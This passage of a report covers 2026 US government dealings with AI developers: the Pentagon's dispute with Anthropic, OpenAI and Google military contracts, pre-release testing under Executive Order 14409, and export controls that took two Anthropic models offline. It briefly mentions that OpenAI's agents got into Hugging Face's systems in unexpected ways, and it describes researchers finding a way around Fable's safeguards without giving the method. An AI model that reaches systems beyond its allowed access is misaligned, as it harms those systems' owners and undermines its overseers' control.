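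Before this, the government had used the designation only against foreign companies. Federal rules define the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system, which is an odd fit for a supplier that openly states what it won't allow. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the government's measures, but the Pentagon's own designation survived an appeal in September, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports.

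The department missed its deadline at the end of August. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in military operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

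Officials changed who could use Claude but failed to change the conditions on its use. Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost the customer. The most influential officials were Hegseth and Michael, both political appointees. Security officials did not all take the same position. Intelligence agencies, including the CIA, which uses Claude, were pressing both sides to settle.

### What OpenAI agreed to

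Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. They outlined a deal within a day and settled the final details on Friday night, hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Earlier that week, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it can enforce its red lines because it runs the model in the cloud, keeps full control of the safeguards, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. It denies supplying a version without guardrails.

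The published wording on weapons is weaker than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the department can't loosen the limit by rewriting its own rules. But the only department policy that the published wording identifies by date is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. That directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and department officials decide what is appropriate.

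According to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, noticed another gap. A model could be part of an autonomous weapon without "directing" it if something else makes the final decision. Shoker was about as critical of Anthropic, whose position left room for autonomous weapons once models become reliable enough.

OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached Michael after a public backlash and they agreed to revise the terms. The new wording, which OpenAI published on 2 March, bars intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking of Americans with commercially acquired data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

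This is close to what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic three days earlier. One explanation is that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still permit bulk analysis of Americans' data that targets no particular person. Another is that officials were willing to give OpenAI something they would not give Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without comparing the full drafts, and OpenAI has published only extracts. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public therefore had to take Altman's assurances on trust.

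### Google and the May agreements

Google signed its own agreement on classified work in April. It lets the government use Google's AI for any lawful purpose and requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, which relies on a report by The Information. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

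If that report is accurate, Google's contract gives officials power over its safeguards, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own. Google may still be able to dispute a particular request, despite its duty to help. The table compares what has become public about the terms.

| Company | Permitted uses | Control of safeguards | Limits on surveillance and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its proposal, which the Pentagon rejected) | Lawful uses with two exceptions | Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
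| OpenAI (February, revised in March) | All lawful purposes | OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Google (April) | Any lawful government purpose | Google, which must help to adjust them on request | The system "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight |

"Should not" usually expresses a weaker duty than "shall not", and Google's phrase about human oversight weakens it further. A company can also limit its military work without a contract clause. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*.

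On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies for its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. Senator Elizabeth Warren's July letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) lists Oracle as an eighth. All of them accepted "lawful operational use", but the department had not published the contracts or told Congress whether every company got the same terms.

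Warren asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. If Reflection delivers a model to the Pentagon before releasing it publicly, the military will have a model that outsiders have not been able to test.

Michael told CNBC that day that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, but he called its Mythos model "a separate national security moment". The department was thus excluding the company from one set of contracts while treating its newest model as too important to ignore. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

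### Why dependence worries the military

In a statement about the dispute quoted by KIOS, the Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a company's terms of service should not add restrictions beyond the law. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) describes President Trump and defence officials as irate that Amodei might have any say over military operations.

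Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that its exceptions covered broad kinds of use, not decisions in the field. This answers the complaint about command fairly well, because a limit agreed in advance, which officers can plan around, is very different from a supplier judging each mission.

It answers the worry about dependence less well, because a company that hosts a model can alter or withdraw it at any time. Anthropic may never have intended to do either during a war, but a military planner has to consider what a supplier could do as well as what it has done. Most of the judges who heard the appeal accepted a version of this concern. They found enough evidence for the department to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute might make it unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds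 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon depended on Claude, which Palantir had built into its Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence and other data. Removing Claude from the department took more than seven months. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play".

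The same delay also weakens the government's case because using Claude in a war for seven months is hard to reconcile with a belief that it might fail or be sabotaged and so endanger troops. Anthropic had also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost until the department had a replacement, rather than withdraw them suddenly.

OpenAI's agreement doesn't remove the problem either, because OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards and can update its classifiers, which could change how the system responds. In his January strategy, Hegseth also asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A department that replaces its models that often has to accept frequent changes in their behaviour, whatever the contract allows.

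The strategy's partial remedy is to build systems from parts that another company can replace. Having several suppliers also helps, unless they all insist on the same limits. The department could also run a copy of a model on its own computers and refuse updates. That would protect it if the developer withdrew the model, but the copy would soon be out of date, and the developer could no longer check how the military was using it.

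Suppliers already find it hard to see how their models are used. The Intercept recounts that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. A use restriction has limited value if the company can't see the use, which is probably why OpenAI so strongly emphasises its own classifiers and cleared staff.

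### What each side could lose

Suppose that Larch's model is worth $300 million a year to a defence ministry, but a restriction Larch insists on reduces this by $80 million. If no other company can supply the ministry's classified network, the ministry will complain but accept a model worth $220 million. Then a rival called Birch offers an unrestricted model worth $250 million a year, and switching would cost $20 million. The ministry would get $230 million from Birch in the first year, so it now has a better option than accepting the same restriction. It switches, even though Larch's model would be worth more without the restriction.

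Larch may still refuse to drop the restriction. If it makes $40 million from the contract but expects to lose $60 million in customers and staff by dropping the restriction, it will prefer to lose the contract. To change its mind, the ministry has to threaten something worth more to Larch, such as its business with other companies.

Anthropic stood to lose up to $200 million of military work and some smaller civilian contracts. It could survive without the Pentagon's money, because investors valued it at $380 billion and it had already given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much more serious threat, because many of them also buy or resell Claude. Once the formal letter turned out to be narrower than his order, Anthropic had less reason to give in.

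By the Friday deadline, Pentagon officials had two possible replacements for Anthropic, the only supplier that had provided models for classified systems during the Pentagon's pilot programme. xAI had reached a deal on classified systems by 23 February, and the outline of a deal with OpenAI followed two or three days later. These alternatives weakened Anthropic's position, even though the United States was a day away from attacking Iran. Neither replacement had to be ready by the deadline, because the military could keep using Claude during the handover period.

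Resource dependence theory would predict that the new suppliers weakened Anthropic's position. It may also explain why OpenAI could get better surveillance terms on 2 March. With Anthropic gone, the department needed OpenAI more, and the backlash had put OpenAI's agreement in doubt. The May agreements then strengthened the department's position again. According to press reports that Warren cites, some officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

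The bargaining was about more than commercial terms. A senior Pentagon official told Axios that the problem with Amodei was "ideological", and Michael publicly called him a liar. The Decoder reports that Trump told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had already written his post against Anthropic. Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, thought that Anthropic's demands largely matched existing law and that the Pentagon wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other suppliers. If so, the Pentagon may have been willing to accept more trouble to remove Claude than the two restrictions had ever caused it. Amodei had said that, to his knowledge, neither restriction had hindered the military's use of Claude.

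### Does any of this reach the public version?

A company can give the military different safeguards without changing what the public gets. Google says its agreement provides access to its commercial models through a programming interface, with no custom work or model development. Its filters are separate software around the model, so it could relax them for the Pentagon and keep them unchanged for everyone else. The refusal rates in P00003 also applied to a special version for the military.

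The 30-day rule is the firmest connection between defence contracts and public releases. Hegseth made it a primary criterion for buying models, so a company that wants military business has a reason to prepare the classified version before the public launch. In principle, it could delay the launch until that version was nearly ready. But the 30 days start when the company releases the model to the public, so the company still chooses the launch date. No developer is known to have moved a launch to meet the rule.

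Changes made for soldiers could also reach the public through training. If a company reduced refusals by retraining a model it also sells to the public, ordinary users would get the more permissive behaviour too. Researchers could look for this by asking successive public versions the same questions and checking whether refusals fell most for questions on military subjects. They would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that the company reduced refusals because all customers find needless ones annoying.

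After the break, while Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk, it restricted Mythos Preview, which suggests that security concerns can affect a launch without a defence contract.

OpenAI had a Pentagon contract when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models to 20 partners in June, but officials influenced that release outside the contract. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had shown government officials the models' abilities and agreed to a phased release. OpenAI did not want this "government access process" to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and network defenders.

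## What part do security agencies play before a model is released?

Government officials asked OpenAI to limit its June 2026 launch of GPT-5.6, though no contract obliged it to do so. By then the government had been testing unreleased models for almost two years, at first through a small body in the Commerce Department. An executive order in June 2026 gave the NSA a leading role. On paper, a company can decline to take part at any stage and still launch its model.

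### Testing at the Commerce Department

CAISI, the department's testing body, works through agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. The agreements cover testing before and after launch, as well as joint research.

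By that May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not link any of the results to a changed launch. A developer might have held a model back to wait for CAISI's findings, because it lacked chips, or because it never meant to sell the model. Officials therefore regularly see models early and could affect a release, but the evaluations are not evidence that they have done so.

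Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks but could complete 70 of the 100 if it never refused. A tester would see at most five successes with the public version and 70 with the unguarded one. The higher figure matters more if a thief copies the weights or users learn to get around the refusals, while the lower one is a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do on launch day. A company and an agency could therefore disagree about whether the same model is ready without either making a mistake.

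The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which makes sense for some dangers because a realistic test may use secret knowledge of weapons or of how foreign hackers work. A developer may therefore receive a result without seeing the tasks behind it, much as Anthropic received a list of nuclear warning signs without the reasons for them.

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which evaluators from other agencies give feedback. The founding members in November 2024 included the NSA, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the Energy Department with its national laboratories, as Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) reported. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also belong, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking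 part, according to NIST.

The Pentagon office in that group also awarded the $200 million contracts of July 2025, so it both buys models and belongs to a body that helps test them. This gives developers who hope for a contract a reason to be generous with access. The office also has a reason to play down the dangers of a new model it badly wants, or at least not to ask for a delay. No public evidence suggests that either motive has affected an evaluation, but a company would find it hard to keep testing separate from sales when dealing with the office.

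### Two directors gone by July

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left as director in April 2026 after about four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises a *Washington Post* report that the White House had Burns removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk weeks earlier.

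Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and gave no such reason. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but in both the administration picked a specialist from the leading laboratories and then changed its mind.

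His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

If the *Post* is right, White House political staff had more say over who runs the tests than the testers or the security agencies did. The episode also shows why government testing can be hard to staff. Many of the people best able to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so an administration in a dispute with one of those companies will have fewer qualified people to choose from.

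### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 made the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the defence secretary) and CISA (acting for the homeland security secretary) jointly responsible for the new system and gave them 60 days to design it. The order does not mention CAISI, but it required the three bodies to consult others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

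Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can hack. They also decide how high a model must score to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the final decision on that threshold, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the defence department. Commerce is not on this list, so the body that had already run more than 40 evaluations has no guaranteed part in setting the threshold.

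The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at breaking into computers would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Federal Register text makes the director responsible for the threshold but leaves "the Federal Government" to determine with the developer whether a particular model has reached it, without specifying which agency. In practice, the agency that wrote the tests will presumably run them or explain the results.

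A developer may see the assessments only "as appropriate". Keeping the tasks secret makes sense because companies could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But, as with the nuclear list, a company can't fully check the result.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has warned that intelligence agencies could monopolise such tests. On Hickson's theory, a monopoly would give them a great deal of power because they would be so hard to replace, and it would also make their mistakes hard to notice. The NSA has no monopoly at present, since developers, CAISI and the British government also run hacking tests, but only the NSA's test decides whether a model is covered.

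Section 3(b) then describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and security. It can also work with the government to choose trusted partners who will get the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

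The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not from the public launch. A company that handed over a model on 1 March could give it to partners on 31 March and to the public much later, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage lasts. Officials who wanted a longer delay before the public launch could therefore gain more time by asking the developer to extend that stage than by using all of their 30 days, but the order gives them no right to insist on an extension.

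The order also has no provision for disagreements between the two sides about a partner. "Collaborate" could mean that officials suggest partners, that they can reject them, or that a company sends them a list and gets no response.

The administration relies mainly on section 3(c) to answer the charge that it has created a licensing system. Under that provision, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The provision does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves any powers those laws already give officials. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, which section 3(c) did not prevent.

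A developer would also find it hard to enforce section 3(c) in court, because the order, like most executive orders, states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### The draft that Trump would not sign

A May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* recounts that the signing ceremony did not go ahead, although technology executives had already gathered at the White House for it. Trump explained that he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

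The length of the review matters because leading developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months. A 90-day review could easily last longer than the gap between releases. A company would then have to launch a model it had already surpassed or ask officials to start again on its successor. Thirty days is still a long time when developers are competing closely, but a developer can fit the review into the weeks it already spends on final testing.

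It is unclear who asked for 90 days. It was probably the security agencies, and if so, the change is a good example of the president overruling them. His objection was about speed, and the final order still gave the NSA's director authority over the threshold.

### A framework that only participants have read

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then. The government therefore seems to have completed the voluntary agreement without showing the final version to the companies expected to join it.

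The White House planned to share details of the framework only with companies in the process, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A small company that expects to build a covered model in a year can't plan for a review whose terms it hasn't read, while its largest competitors can.

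The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign of when that might change. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place. OpenAI chose to disclose the review of its Astra model, which Altman called "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had by then sued for the text. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the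 two sides.

"Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, is only seven pages long, so unless the details are in other papers, it must leave many decisions to the officials who apply it.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August. When reporters asked about publication, the official replied that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, which suggested that the framework was unclassified. In October, however, the government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national security information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the document may contain both classified and unclassified passages. Agencies usually black out the classified parts of a mixed document and release the rest, but the government told Protect Democracy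 that it could not separate out anything fit to release.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy. It argues that the government isn't hiding a reliable safety test, since nobody has one yet, and compares AI to aviation in the 1920s. On this view, the framework is mainly a way for the government to learn what is coming. That knowledge could help with both attack and defence, so the government would naturally keep it private.

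That reasonably explains why the NSA would want early access, but it undermines the idea that the review protects the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an outside evaluation is meant to give people a second opinion on a company's claims. People can't rely on that opinion without knowing who gave it or what they looked for. The article accepts that some test details should stay secret and proposes withholding only those. Protect Democracy's lawsuit similarly seeks only the procedure, the participants and the terms, not the benchmark or the threshold.

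### Who gets a model early

The most informative entries on the government's list are 28 messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September and totalling 46 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, the government describes them as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". Earlier reports had suggested only that the White House might approve early users, but by the government's description it was already doing so.

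When the government explained why the messages were confidential, it said that the partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A company therefore seems to propose its own customers, and officials reply with the names they have cleared. This effectively lets officials veto partners, since a company is unlikely to give a model to a customer whom the government has declined to clear. It gives them less power to add partners of their own.

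The list of withheld records does not show how many customers officials removed, or which companies and models were involved. The procedure was an intrusive formality if officials cleared every customer, but an important instrument of policy if they often removed foreign companies or firms that had annoyed the president.

The first message came more than a month before the framework, which supports Semafor's expectation that the document would mirror reviews already under way. Officials seem to have worked out the practice with individual companies in June and written the rules afterwards.

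Hospitals and water companies left off the list of trusted partners stay exposed for longer, and secrecy makes this worse because they may not know that the list exists. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that independent software developers have no visible way to become trusted partners, although much of the world's software depends on their code. The executive order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate, but whether any of them has received a covered model is not public.

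### Gold Eagle

The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Models such as Mythos Preview can find flaws much faster than people can repair them. Several companies may also scan the same program and report the same flaw while nobody checks another program. Gold Eagle is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

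Gold Eagle has no authority over releases, but it could still affect them, because whoever keeps the list of unrepaired flaws is best placed to say whether defenders have had enough time to install patches. If officials told a company that 400 serious flaws in the electricity grid's software were still unrepaired, its executives would find it very difficult to launch a model that week, and they would have no independent way to check the number.

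The NSA's role in the arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the agency protects American military networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired flaws help it do that. It might therefore want some patches to come later than a software company would. There is no evidence that the NSA has slowed a repair through Gold Eagle, and because the Treasury is in charge, the NSA could not do so without persuading others.

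The White House has not named the participating companies or published their terms. The government's list of withheld records includes nothing described as terms of participation, so companies may be taking part without a standard written agreement. The companies want legal protection. A 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyber threats from some lawsuits, but when Gold Eagle began, that protection was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official said at the launch that without an extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy says the law protects those who share information but does not authorise anyone to run a clearinghouse.

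### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's June launch is the best evidence that officials have changed a release through this system. In its announcement on 26 June, the company attributed the limited preview to a government request and said it had told officials who the partners were. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

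The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. Together they nearly meet all three conditions for influence. Officials were in a position to affect the launch, they asked for a change, and the company had been planning something else. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about twelve days after the preview began.

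Altman is the only source for the planned open launch, and he had an interest in blaming somebody else for customers' disappointment. A shortage of chips could also explain why the launch was not open. But OpenAI's claim that the government made a request is probably true. Inventing one would have been risky while OpenAI was negotiating with the same officials for permission to go further, and the company made the claim in its formal announcement as well as on social media.

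It is less clear which officials were responsible, because OpenAI referred only to the US government. The first of the 28 messages about trusted partners dates from the day before the preview, which would fit a decision by the National Cyber Director's office, but the list does not link that message to OpenAI. The request could also have come from the NSA after a test, from Commerce, or from political staff who had just seen the reaction to Anthropic's suspension. The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that the government influenced a release, but weaker evidence that security specialists did.

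### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner argues in a Center for American Progress article that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but he notes that experts across the political spectrum have described the system in the same way. In his view, no single step amounts to a licence, but together the steps mean that the executive decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June turned the "voluntary" framework into a threat, because every other developer saw what could happen to a company that displeased officials.

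Conner worries most about abuse. He writes that without public rules, the administration could in theory make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could hold up one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content. He does not claim that any of this has happened. He also concedes that some government action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

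The administration says in section 3(c) of the order that companies still decide whether to release a model. Trump later told reporters, in the autumn, that he was "seeing tremendous self-policing" by the industry (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). No law requires a developer to submit a model, and the order gives no official the power to reject one.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company's freedom to refuse depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. Suppose the review would delay Larch's release by a month, at a cost of $50 million. Larch estimates that if it skips the review, there is a 1% chance the government will later suspend the model, which would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so Larch skips the review. Then the government suspends a competitor's models, and Larch raises its estimate to 10%. The expected loss is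 now $100 million, so Larch takes part, even though the rules have not changed.

The example also shows how the licensing argument could be wrong. Larch might submit its model even if it did not feel threatened, because the NSA may find a danger Larch's own staff missed, or because customers like to hear that the government has looked at a product. Taking part therefore does not prove that a company was pressured. Altman could have been sincere when he described the Astra review as productive, or he could have said so because he will need the agency again.

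The best test of Conner's argument would be a case where a developer declined a review and released a covered model anyway. It would seriously weaken the argument if the developer faced no consequences, and almost prove it if the developer was punished for declining. Companies don't have to disclose whether they took part in a review, so one might already have refused without outsiders knowing.

On the evidence so far, "licensing" seems too strong a word for the written framework but about right for the twelve days OpenAI waited. OpenAI had a finished product that it planned to sell, and it did not go ahead until officials agreed. A real licensing system would at least have given it published criteria, a deadline and someone to appeal to. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accepts that the government should test frontier models rigorously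 but objects to its doing so without legislation or outside oversight. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The intelligence chief's task force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton has led since October, has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. Under its charter, the group is to look for ways to strengthen the federal response using existing powers, according to *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*. This suggests the administration did not expect to ask Congress for a licensing law.

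The task force's first published deadlines put the work of testing on the companies rather than the government, even though an intelligence chief is in charge. The deadlines build on an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a self-regulatory approach.

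At a meeting on 3 December, the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

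These promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the existing deadlines requires a company to delay a launch until it has their findings. The accord could still weaken the security agencies' position over time. If auditors become good at judging models, a company will have a respected second opinion to set against an agency's classified one.

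### Britain and China

Britain relies on developers agreeing to give early access, as the American order does, but keeps the testers further from the intelligence agencies. Its AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry, which employs the researchers directly. Many of them came from AI companies and universities, and the institute works with defence scientists on some dangers. It has no power to stop a release, though a company that disliked its findings would have to consider what the institute might publish.

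Chinese officials can veto a release, a power that section 3(c) disclaims. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must assess its security and register it with the authorities. In practice, the company needs their acceptance before it can launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship, runs the system, though companies and contractors do much of the testing. The checks have focused much more on forbidden political content and other illegal material than on hacking. The regulator can therefore block a chatbot for what it says about the Communist Party. The NSA's director, by contrast, sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability but has to rely on a company's agreement.

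## What happened when the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

The US Commerce Department, unlike the NSA's director, can restrict a model without the company's agreement, because it can require a licence to export sensitive technology. On 12 June 2026 it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic launched them. Anthropic took both models offline that night. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

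### Before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work and offered Fable 5 to everyone. Fable's classifiers passed requests about hacking, chemistry and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Fortune (2026), at least 95% of sessions in early data involved no such handoff.

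The public launch therefore depended on the safeguards working. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, points out that a "universal jailbreak", a method that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would have given every Fable user what only the Glasswing partners were supposed to have. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company had warned that somebody probably would eventually.

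It is unclear whether officials approved the launch. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. Two days later, Anthropic said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In the same article, administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. That complaint is weak because the order was voluntary and the agencies had not yet finished its framework. But Anthropic had some warning. Several sources said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had made clear this release would be the order's first test.

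Anthropic and the government had also just argued about who could use the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Glasswing, and then disclosed that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which cites the *Washington Post*. The White House says it threatened export controls over this. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the customer without any such threat.

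According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration did not impose them at that point.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The final dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

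Sources give two accounts of how that conversation came about. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and that officials urged him to speak to Bessent. He also said he was worried about every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. But a source in a Politico report, summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems. At least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning.

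Bessent was an understandable choice because he was leading the administration's response to Mythos. He had that role largely because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Amodei, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles joined the internal discussion. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* names four more participants, three from the White House and one from Commerce. None of the officials named is a defence or intelligence official.

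At about 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for any foreign national, in any country, to use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

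The administration wanted the models withdrawn. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction, and when Amodei called to say that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Although the suspension was a national security measure, it led companies to hurriedly replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, Axios reported. Some customers' automated work also stopped halfway through.

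### Was Fable more dangerous than its rivals?

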